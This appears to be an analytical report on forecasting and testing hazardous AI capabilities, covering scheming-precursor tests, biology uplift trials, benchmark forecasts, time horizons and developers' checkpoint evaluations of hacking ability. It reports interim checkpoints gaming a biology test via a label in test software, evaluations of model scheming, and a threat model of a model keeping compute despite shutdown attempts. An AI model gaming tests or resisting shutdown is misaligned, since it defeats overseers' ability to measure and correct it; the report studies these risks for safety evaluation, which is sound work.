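Apollo first compared the results with the models' general scores and found a correlation of 0.816 for the precursors but only 0.412 for the scheming tests, which was not statistically significant. If the relation is linear, general ability would account for about two-thirds of the variation between models on the precursors and about a sixth on the scheming tests. The precursors may therefore have measured something closer to general ability than to scheming.

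Apollo then tested whether the precursors could serve as a warning. A developer might, for example, worry about scheming only once a model passed 30% of the precursor tests. This would be safe only if no model below 30% did well on the scheming tests. At each level of difficulty, Apollo tried 100 pairs of limits, one for the precursor tests and one for the scheming tests. Some pairs missed few scheming models, but often only because the scheming limit was so high that hardly any model could reach it. Many of the more useful pairs missed models that did scheme.

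A precursor should also be easier than the ability it precedes. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions, but not of the hard ones. The hard precursors often depended on a single unusual insight, such as suspecting that something was altering the model's own output. Even very capable models missed it and scored zero. When Apollo tried to predict scheming scores directly from precursor scores, the predictions were poor overall, though better between the easy versions than between the medium or hard ones.

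Apollo judged this level of reliability clearly too low for high-stakes decisions. It recommended measuring the capability of interest directly whenever possible, and building a precursor only after trying to do so.

The study is small, and Apollo describes it as less rigorous than a published paper. Scheming is also unusually hard to predict because the tests measure propensity as well as ability. A model that could scheme but didn't would get a low score, which no test of ability could have predicted. Precursors for hacking or biology might work better. But Apollo made its predictions when it could already see which versions of the tests agreed best, which a developer using the precursors in May 2024 could not have known.

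Apollo's advice still leaves the developer with a direct test that may give a score of zero until it is too late. As a compromise, testers could make the direct test easier instead of testing a different skill. They could give the model hints or complete some of the steps for it, then track how much help it needs as training continues. Apollo's easy versions did something similar. But testers would need a check like Apollo's on the hazard in question to know how much warning this gave.

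### Test scores and what people can do

For some hazards, even a good direct test of the model does not measure how much it would help the person using it. A model might answer every question about laboratory work correctly without enabling a beginner to do that work. Around the time of its o3 model, OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises the company for not explaining how it inferred this from its test results, or what result would have changed its mind.

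Uplift trials directly measure how much access to AI models improves people's performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The novices with models also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

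The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. A test of the model alone would have overestimated what these people could do with it, at least on that benchmark. The participants usually tried to verify the models' answers, and may have rejected some that were correct. There were exceptions. On a broad set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

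*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

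Models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Other results suggested a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

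After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests some benefit and probably rules out a very large one, but it is compatible with no benefit or a slight disadvantage.

The main result is weak evidence of safety because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and outside forecasters had also expected more successes and a clear benefit from models. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By the standard formula, an 80% chance would require roughly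 310 people in each group.

The two trials used models of the same generation, so differences in the tasks and participants probably explain more of the gap in results than the models do. Much laboratory skill is physical or visual, and participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On one task, the models often made technical errors that a beginner could not recognise. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which suggests that encouraging more use would not have changed much. A trained biologist might get more from the same models, but neither trial tested that.

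A developer could raise a false alarm about laboratory work by relying on the computer-based results, or miss a real gain in planning and problem-solving by relying on the laboratory result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate.

### Why trials cannot keep up with training

A laboratory trial takes too long to guide a training run. In the 100-day run described earlier, a fourfold rule required tests on days 20 and 80. An eight-week trial begun on day 20 with that day's checkpoint would end on day 76, before any analysis of the results. By then, the model would have had almost four times as much training as the version used in the trial.

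The developer also couldn't run another trial with the same people, because after eight weeks in a laboratory they would no longer be novices. Each trial needs new recruits, safety training, equipment and paid time. Smaller trials are quicker but much less precise. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. With five people in each group, even a difference of three successes to none would not be statistically significant.

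Tests of the model alone are far faster, but they don't show what a beginner could do with the model. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological threats, had access to checkpoints of one unreleased model for only a week in April 2026. In that week it found that the model scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's question-based biology tests, although the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive.

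Trial results also go out of date quickly. In Hong's trial, the researchers gave participants access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it, so the outcome does not describe any single model. They published their findings in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by April SecureBio was testing a much newer generation of models. People also become better at using AI, and new tools make its advice easier to follow, so the same model could provide more help in a later trial.

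A developer could run a trial occasionally to find out what its test scores mean in practice, then rely on the faster tests until the next trial. This assumes that a given score keeps representing the same amount of practical help. But a model that made fewer errors in technical details, or that could watch a beginner work and correct mistakes, might give more practical help without scoring much higher on a written test.

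## Forecasts compared with what happened

Laboratory trials go out of date within months, so a developer planning safeguards for next year's model has to estimate what that model will be able to do. Researchers and companies have published several such estimates for specific dates, many of which have passed. On computer-based tests, models have mostly reached the predicted levels early, in one case by at least five years. But a panel overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory.

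### Predicting scores from a release date

Companies no longer publish the training compute of most of their leading models, so outsiders cannot easily apply a scaling law to them. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead used release dates to predict the best agents' scores on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering and gives expert-level work a score of 1.

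They fitted two equations, one after the other:

Rating = c·Date + d

Score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(Rating − M)))

The first is a straight line through the models that held the record when they came out. The rating works like a chess rating and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The second is an S-shaped curve, fitted to all the models, that converts a rating into a benchmark score. M is the rating at which a model would score 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is.

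Suppose the best model has a rating of 1,300 and the top rating rises by 10 points a month, so it should reach 1,420 in a year. If M is 1,400 and k is 0.015, the best score would rise from 18% to 57% over the year. Better tools and prompts let a model with the same rating score higher, which lowers M. If they lowered M to 1,300, the best score would be 50% now and 86% in a year. In this example, better elicitation raises the score as much as ten months of progress would.

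With the researchers' simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62%. Because of this gap, the researchers made a low forecast from the scores of 17 models with the simple tools, and a high forecast that also used the best public results. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's scores for eight models, which METR obtained with little elicitation.

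| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Strong performance expected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume high elicitation.

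Before making these forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on 38 existing models by fitting it to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. For record-holding models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points. The error was 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from dates, and 19.7 when they used training computation instead of the date in the two-step method. But some of these tests covered only two months, and they used ordinary benchmarks instead of tests of agents, so they provided little evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for agents a year ahead.

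The software forecast was fairly accurate. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, six points below the high forecast for January.

The hacking forecast was much too low. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 100% on a 35-task subset of Cybench. The high forecast would have reached about 75% by April if it followed its S-curve from 66% in January to 90% in December. The full benchmark has 40 tasks, so a model that solved those 35 and failed the other five would still score 87.5%.

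The error has at least two likely causes. Few people had tried to get the best out of models on Cybench by early 2025, so the high forecast was only 11 points above the low one and probably did not represent good elicitation. Most of the models in the data also predated the spread of reasoning models, which can use much more computation on each problem. Some of the researchers already thought the estimates were too conservative for this reason, according to a summary Apollo Research published in February 2025.

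The RE-Bench forecast is hard to judge. Its interval covers nearly eight years, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### What expert panels expected in biology

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated when models would reach several capabilities relevant to biological weapons. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

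In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the best team after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare existing models with real teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. Models had probably also reached another of the capabilities, answering long written questions about making biological threats well.

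Part of the mistake was that the panel underestimated what models could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been able to match individual experts at this kind of troubleshooting for more than a year. A top team is harder to match than one expert, but a panel that knew about the earlier result would probably have chosen an earlier date.

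The panel may also have overestimated how well virologists would score. The test's correct answers are those a few specialists agreed on, and individual experts matched them less often than SecureBio had expected. The experts' median score was 22.1%, compared with 52.0% for the unreleased OpenAI model that SecureBio tested in April 2026. A forecast of when models will match people can therefore be wrong because it misjudges how well people perform.

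The panel also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the top team. Because o3 had already matched the top team, the panel's answers implied a risk of 1.5%.

A later panel gave a lower estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result was public. The panel's median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members and slightly different questions, but it suggests that experts may react less to a test result than they say in advance they would.

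The main purpose of the second survey was to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial before anyone on the panel knew them.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median respondent expected access to AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, though the groups were too small to show how much their accuracy differed. The virologists greatly overestimated how often even the group without AI would succeed, so they may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

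After learning the results, respondents expected 7% of participants with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. These predictions could turn out too low, because models had improved much faster on the virology test than the first panel expected, and a single disappointing result from 2025 is weak evidence about models five years later.

### OpenAI's warnings about its own models

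A developer can see its unfinished models, so it should be able to give better short-term warnings than outsiders. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on June 18, 2025, predicted that upcoming models would reach the company's High level. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI judged that o3 was still below the High level.

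Twenty-nine days later, on July 17, OpenAI released an agent that could browse the web and run programs. The accompanying *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and activated the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Because the interval was so short, OpenAI had very probably started testing the agent before it issued the warning. The warning is therefore weak evidence that the company can predict a model's abilities before training it. It was still useful as preparation, because OpenAI had already added early versions of the safeguards to o3 and other models and could improve them before they were required.

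It is also unclear whether the prediction was correct. The laboratory trial that summer does not settle this, because its participants had minimal laboratory experience and OpenAI's definition concerns novices with some relevant training.

In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published on November 18, OpenAI warned that it expected models to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the near future. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on December 10, reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. In these challenges, a model has to break into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level.

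The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity came out on February 5, 2026, 57 days after the December notice and 79 days after the November system card.

The jump from 27% to 76% is partly a result of how OpenAI calculated the score. It gave a model credit for a challenge if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, so a small change in success per attempt can produce a large change in the score. If all the challenges were equally difficult, a score of 27% would correspond to success on 2.6% of individual attempts, because 1 − (1 − 0.026)¹² is about 0.27. A score of 76% would correspond to about 11%. The actual averages would be higher because real challenges vary in difficulty.

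The result also depended on elicitation. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could continue a task after filling its *context window*, the amount of text it can handle at once, and OpenAI let it use up to ten windows. Irregular, an outside testing company, did not have time to experiment much with this feature. The model solved 26 of Irregular's 41 challenges, while GPT-5 solved 29. A forecaster with only these results would have seen no sign of rapid progress.

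OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that by February, the capture-the-flag score cited in OpenAI's warning had stopped rising, with the new model doing no better than its immediate predecessor. The model improved from 87% to 90% at exploiting flaws in web applications, and it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests.

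OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level. The simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack, for example, and the model solved none of the tasks in Irregular's separate set of multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out the capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious and wrote that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

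Both of OpenAI's predictions came true within three months if a precautionary decision counts as reaching the level, but neither had clearly come true by the time of these releases if the predictions required proof of the capability. Future warnings would be easier to check if the company stated in advance which test results would confirm them. The cyber warning looks justified as a reason to prepare, because only six months after the first High classification, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

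### The length of tasks that agents can finish

METR forecasts agents' progress with a measure called the *time horizon*. METR records or estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length refers to the time a person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

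If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the forecast is:

H(t) = H₀·2^(t/d)

H₀ is today's horizon, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. In March 2025, METR found a doubling time of about seven months for the best models since 2019. After METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole period was similar, at 196 days.

Progress since 2024 has been faster than the seven-month doubling trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an independent analysis of the revision, describes recent growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold a year on the seven-month trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes in August 2025. From there, the slower trend would reach about 7 hours after a year and the faster one more than 22. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* also found that four leading models from 2025 reached their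 horizons one to three months earlier than the seven-month trend predicted.

METR had mentioned the possible acceleration in its original study, but had only six data points for it. Using all the years gives a forecaster a more stable estimate, but it may be out of date. A forecaster who uses only recent years may mistake a temporary burst for a lasting change. According to the independent analysis, growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

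METR has used this trend to estimate an upper limit on near-term risk. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it checked that the model was close to the trend, extended the trend by six months, and then considered whether a model at that level could cause the harms METR was worried about. These included AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and a model obtaining and keeping the computers it needs to run despite attempts to shut it down.

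The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. METR thought the horizon was unlikely to reach 20 hours within six months, and that even 20 hours would be too short for a model to cause those harms. The six-month forecast seems reasonable on either trend, because growth from 2.7 hours would give about 5 hours at the slower rate and 8.5 at the faster one. To reach 20 hours, the horizon would have to double about every two months.

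By late February 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. This did not prove METR's projection wrong, because the projection concerned OpenAI's models and no model had yet passed 20 hours. But with half of the six-month period left, the estimate was already well above what either trend would give for the end of the period.

Some of the increase may come from the measurement. The revised task set differed from the one used for the November figure, and only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new set had times from people who had done them. METR (2026) also corrected an error in its modelling. As the estimate approaches the length of the longest tasks, a few results can change it by hours.

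The estimate also depends on the success rate chosen. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was only about an hour. The 50% figure may be more relevant to an attacker who can easily retry, but one who will trigger an alarm at the first mistake needs a success rate closer to 80%, or higher. Neither figure shows whether the model can do a particular dangerous task, because tasks that take a person the same time can require very different skills.

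### When abilities arrive in the wrong order

A forecast can be wrong about when a model will gain an ability or about which of two abilities it will gain first. Mistakes about the order can be especially dangerous when a developer relies on one ability as a warning of the other.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would score 90% on the software benchmark in March 2026 and 90% on the hacking benchmark in December. A developer who planned to start work on hacking safeguards when agents reached the software score would have expected to have nine months. The developer would still have had nine months if both abilities had arrived six months early, but only one month if the software score had arrived on time and the hacking score eight months early. Anthropic's perfect result on the Cybench subset came in April, about a month after the forecast date for software.

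Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap between a precursor ability and the hazardous one may be shorter than expected. More frequent testing can help with this, because the developer will notice the precursor sooner. It cannot help with another failure they warn about, in which the hazardous ability arrives before the precursor.

OpenAI could have missed the change in February 2026 if it had watched only capture-the-flag scores. The scores rose sharply in 2025 but did not change between its last two models, while the number of simulated networks the models could break into rose by half. The models may already have had good enough individual hacking skills but struggled to combine them over a long attack.

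In biology, the gap between models doing well on written tests and helping beginners with practical work was longer than some forecasters feared. Models matched the best team of virologists on a written test in April 2025, but a trial that began two months later found no significant benefit for beginners who used models in practical work.

OpenAI plans as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, so it does not have to rely on a date or a precursor. However, it has to prepare safeguards that some models may not need.

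## Tests on checkpoints of the largest models

A developer that prepares safeguards for every new model must still determine how strong those safeguards need to be. Forecasts are too uncertain for this, so the developer tests the large model itself, using checkpoints from training and the versions it might release. In August 2026, OpenAI became more alarmed about Astra after a few days of such tests. It released the model four weeks later.

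### From a checkpoint to a decision

The developer first chooses checkpoints, mostly from post-training, when the model can follow instructions and use tools. Testing several of them shows whether an ability is still growing. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints and bases its decision on both the release candidates and the trends during training.

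The developer also needs a helpful-only version, because a refusal lowers a test score as much as a wrong answer does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. The ordinary version of Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%, but the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Those figures correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

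A helpful-only version makes such corrections mostly unnecessary, but it doesn't always score higher, so a careful tester runs both versions and uses the higher score. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. On a test about how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42. These differences may be due to chance, or the extra training may have changed more than the refusals.

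Automated tests come next. The developer can repeat them on each checkpoint and compare the results with the last model's. These tests quickly become too easy. By the time it assessed Astra, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag challenges behind its 2025 cyber warning because its models were scoring close to the maximum. Tests can also contain mistakes. In one biology test, a model had to pick out working protein designs from groups of five without knowing how many worked. Some of OpenAI's interim checkpoints inferred from a label in the test software that exactly one design in each group worked. A developer who didn't read the transcripts could have mistaken the resulting rise in scores for skill in biology.

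If results from the quick tests rise sharply or come close to a warning threshold, testers put more effort into elicitation, such as by allowing more time or letting several copies of the model work together. They then have to judge how the ability is likely to change.

Suppose the warning mark on a hacking test is 60%, and three checkpoints at equal intervals score 25%, 32% and 40%. The odds of success (successes per failure) have risen about 1.4-fold each time. At the same rate, the one remaining interval of training would take the score to about 48%. But if better tools doubled the previous model's odds in the months after its release, the same gain would take this model to about 65%. The developer therefore cannot rule out that the model will reach the mark, even though its best score so far is 20 points lower.

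To rule out a threshold, a developer therefore has to argue that the model would stay below it even with training and elicitation that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI argued this about Astra for the Critical level in biology, which a model reaches if it can either complete the whole engineering cycle without human help or help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the warning mark on all four of the tests that OpenAI now uses for this level. On one test, predicting how well altered viruses would assemble, the mark was 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, about the same as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529.

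The lack of progress on that test is some reassurance that Astra was not about to cross the line. But all four tests are stand-ins for weapons work, and OpenAI describes its marks as preliminary. It set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

A developer can sometimes assess a new model's risks by comparing it with an earlier model instead. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, whose risks it had already analysed, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low with the new model. The comparison saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the analysis of the stronger model carries over to the conclusion about the weaker one.

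### Why a failure proves less than a success

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may come from weak elicitation or bad luck. A model that fails all ten of its attempts could have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success within three attempts.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw this kind of variation in The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true rate was 30%, a tester who ran only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no success. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. Counting steps therefore gave some warning that counting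 only finished attacks would not have given.

Results from an early checkpoint also don't reflect what the model learns afterwards. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Luck could explain the difference, since a gain at least this large would occur about 13% of the time if both checkpoints had a 45% chance of success on each attempt. But a real improvement is more likely, because the later checkpoint also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed.

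Better tools can make as much difference as better training. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation substantially understates the risk, because an attacker uses the model, harness and tools together. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the earlier example of GPT-4 Turbo, which also did far better with improved tools.

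A developer's decision that a model is below a threshold can therefore go out of date without any change to the model. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling its results on Astra a lower bound. More prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness could bring out abilities its testers did not see.

### Claude Opus 4 and the decision to act without proof

Anthropic faced this uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make or obtain and use weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed this threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for every earlier model. Claude Opus 4 knew more about the relevant science than its predecessors.

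Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 under its next level of protection, AI Safety Level 3. Filters checked conversations for a narrow class of weapons-related requests, and Anthropic tightened security around the weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It ruled out the need for the level above that, and it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under its existing protections. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about its agent eight weeks later.

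If the alarm was false, the main downsides were extra security work and some blocked questions from legitimate biologists. But waiting for proof would have left people using the model without those protections if the alarm was correct. Acting before there was proof seems reasonable when the response is filters aimed at a narrow subject, but it would be harder to justify if the response were to stop training.

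A developer that acts without proof also has less reason to look for it later. Anthropic now notes that once the necessary protections are in place, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold, because less depends on the answer. This saves testers' time, but it leaves forecasters with fewer clear records of when a capability arrived, and the company may know less about how far past the threshold its models have gone.

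### How OpenAI reached its finding on Astra

Astra presented a similar problem at a higher level of danger. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Until Astra, OpenAI had rated no model above High.

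OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that the company first concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI based this conclusion on experts' assessments and on tests from the previous few days, which had shown significant advances in hacking and in coding by agents. It called the tests preliminary and continued them.

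The later tests compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model then available to OpenAI's customers.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Exploiting software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
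| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. This score is less impressive than it looks because, in one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen other old flaws in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

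The most direct evidence came from long trials supervised by OpenAI's experts. Astra had web access, ordinary research tools, up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, and the source code of widely used, hardened software. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a browser, so a test that stopped after a day would have missed it. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public one, so the success did not yet mean much. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary account.

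Irregular, the outside company that tested Astra before its release, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite. There were only seven Elite challenges, so a model able to solve a third of such problems would still have about a 6% chance of failing all seven. Astra also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that people cannot very reliably rank these tasks by how difficult they will be for a model.

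OpenAI's successes deserve more weight than Irregular's failures because they show that the model could break into at least some hardened software. We can be less certain that it could break into "many" critical systems. The published account of the expert trials describes a browser and an operating system, so the finding also depends on a judgment about how far those results generalise. Given the other scores, I think OpenAI was right to treat the level as reached.

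### Four weeks between the alarm and the release

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, 26 days after the first alarm, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. If it had started work on safeguards only after confirming the rating, it would have had two days before the release instead of 28.

OpenAI had already paused certain training runs for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, including some for Astra, to improve the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. After the August alarm, it encrypted Astra's checkpoints, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions. It also paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new rules. It kept some larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the main one on August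 28.

To prepare Astra for outside users, OpenAI also trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used separate filters and monitoring to catch some of the harmful requests that Astra didn't refuse, and limited access to the most advanced hacking functions.

OpenAI judged within 28 days that the model was safe to release, and outsiders had little way to check that judgment. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, the security consultant John Strand welcomed the slowdown but argued that companies that had warned of the need for safeguards and then failed to apply them should not police themselves.

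Those four weeks of warning helped OpenAI only against people who had to wait for the public release. The warning came late for guarding against theft of the weights or misbehaviour by the model inside the company. The pause on August 7 shows that some work on Astra had run without the safeguards that OpenAI requires during development at the Critical level.

By July 21, OpenAI knew that its models had broken into Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws, and that one of those models was a research prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on a few real systems do not amount to the Critical level, but in hindsight they were already a reason to expect that the next large model might come close, and to apply the stricter controls before testing it.

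### AISI's test on a hardened network

Outside evidence about Astra's ability to take over a whole network appeared on December 1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it did not contain a deliberate route for the attacker to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

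Each model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no passwords. It had to obtain an administrator credential that would give it control of the Windows systems in the research department. The testers gave it this goal and no hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
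| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The other eleven all succeeded, which implies a true success rate of at least 76% by the same 95% standard as before, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

A one-day limit would have turned at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes into failures, because they took 42.6 hours or more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million here would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded. On The Last Ones, AISI had run some older models beyond 10 million tokens only five times.

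Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' protections for passwords was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

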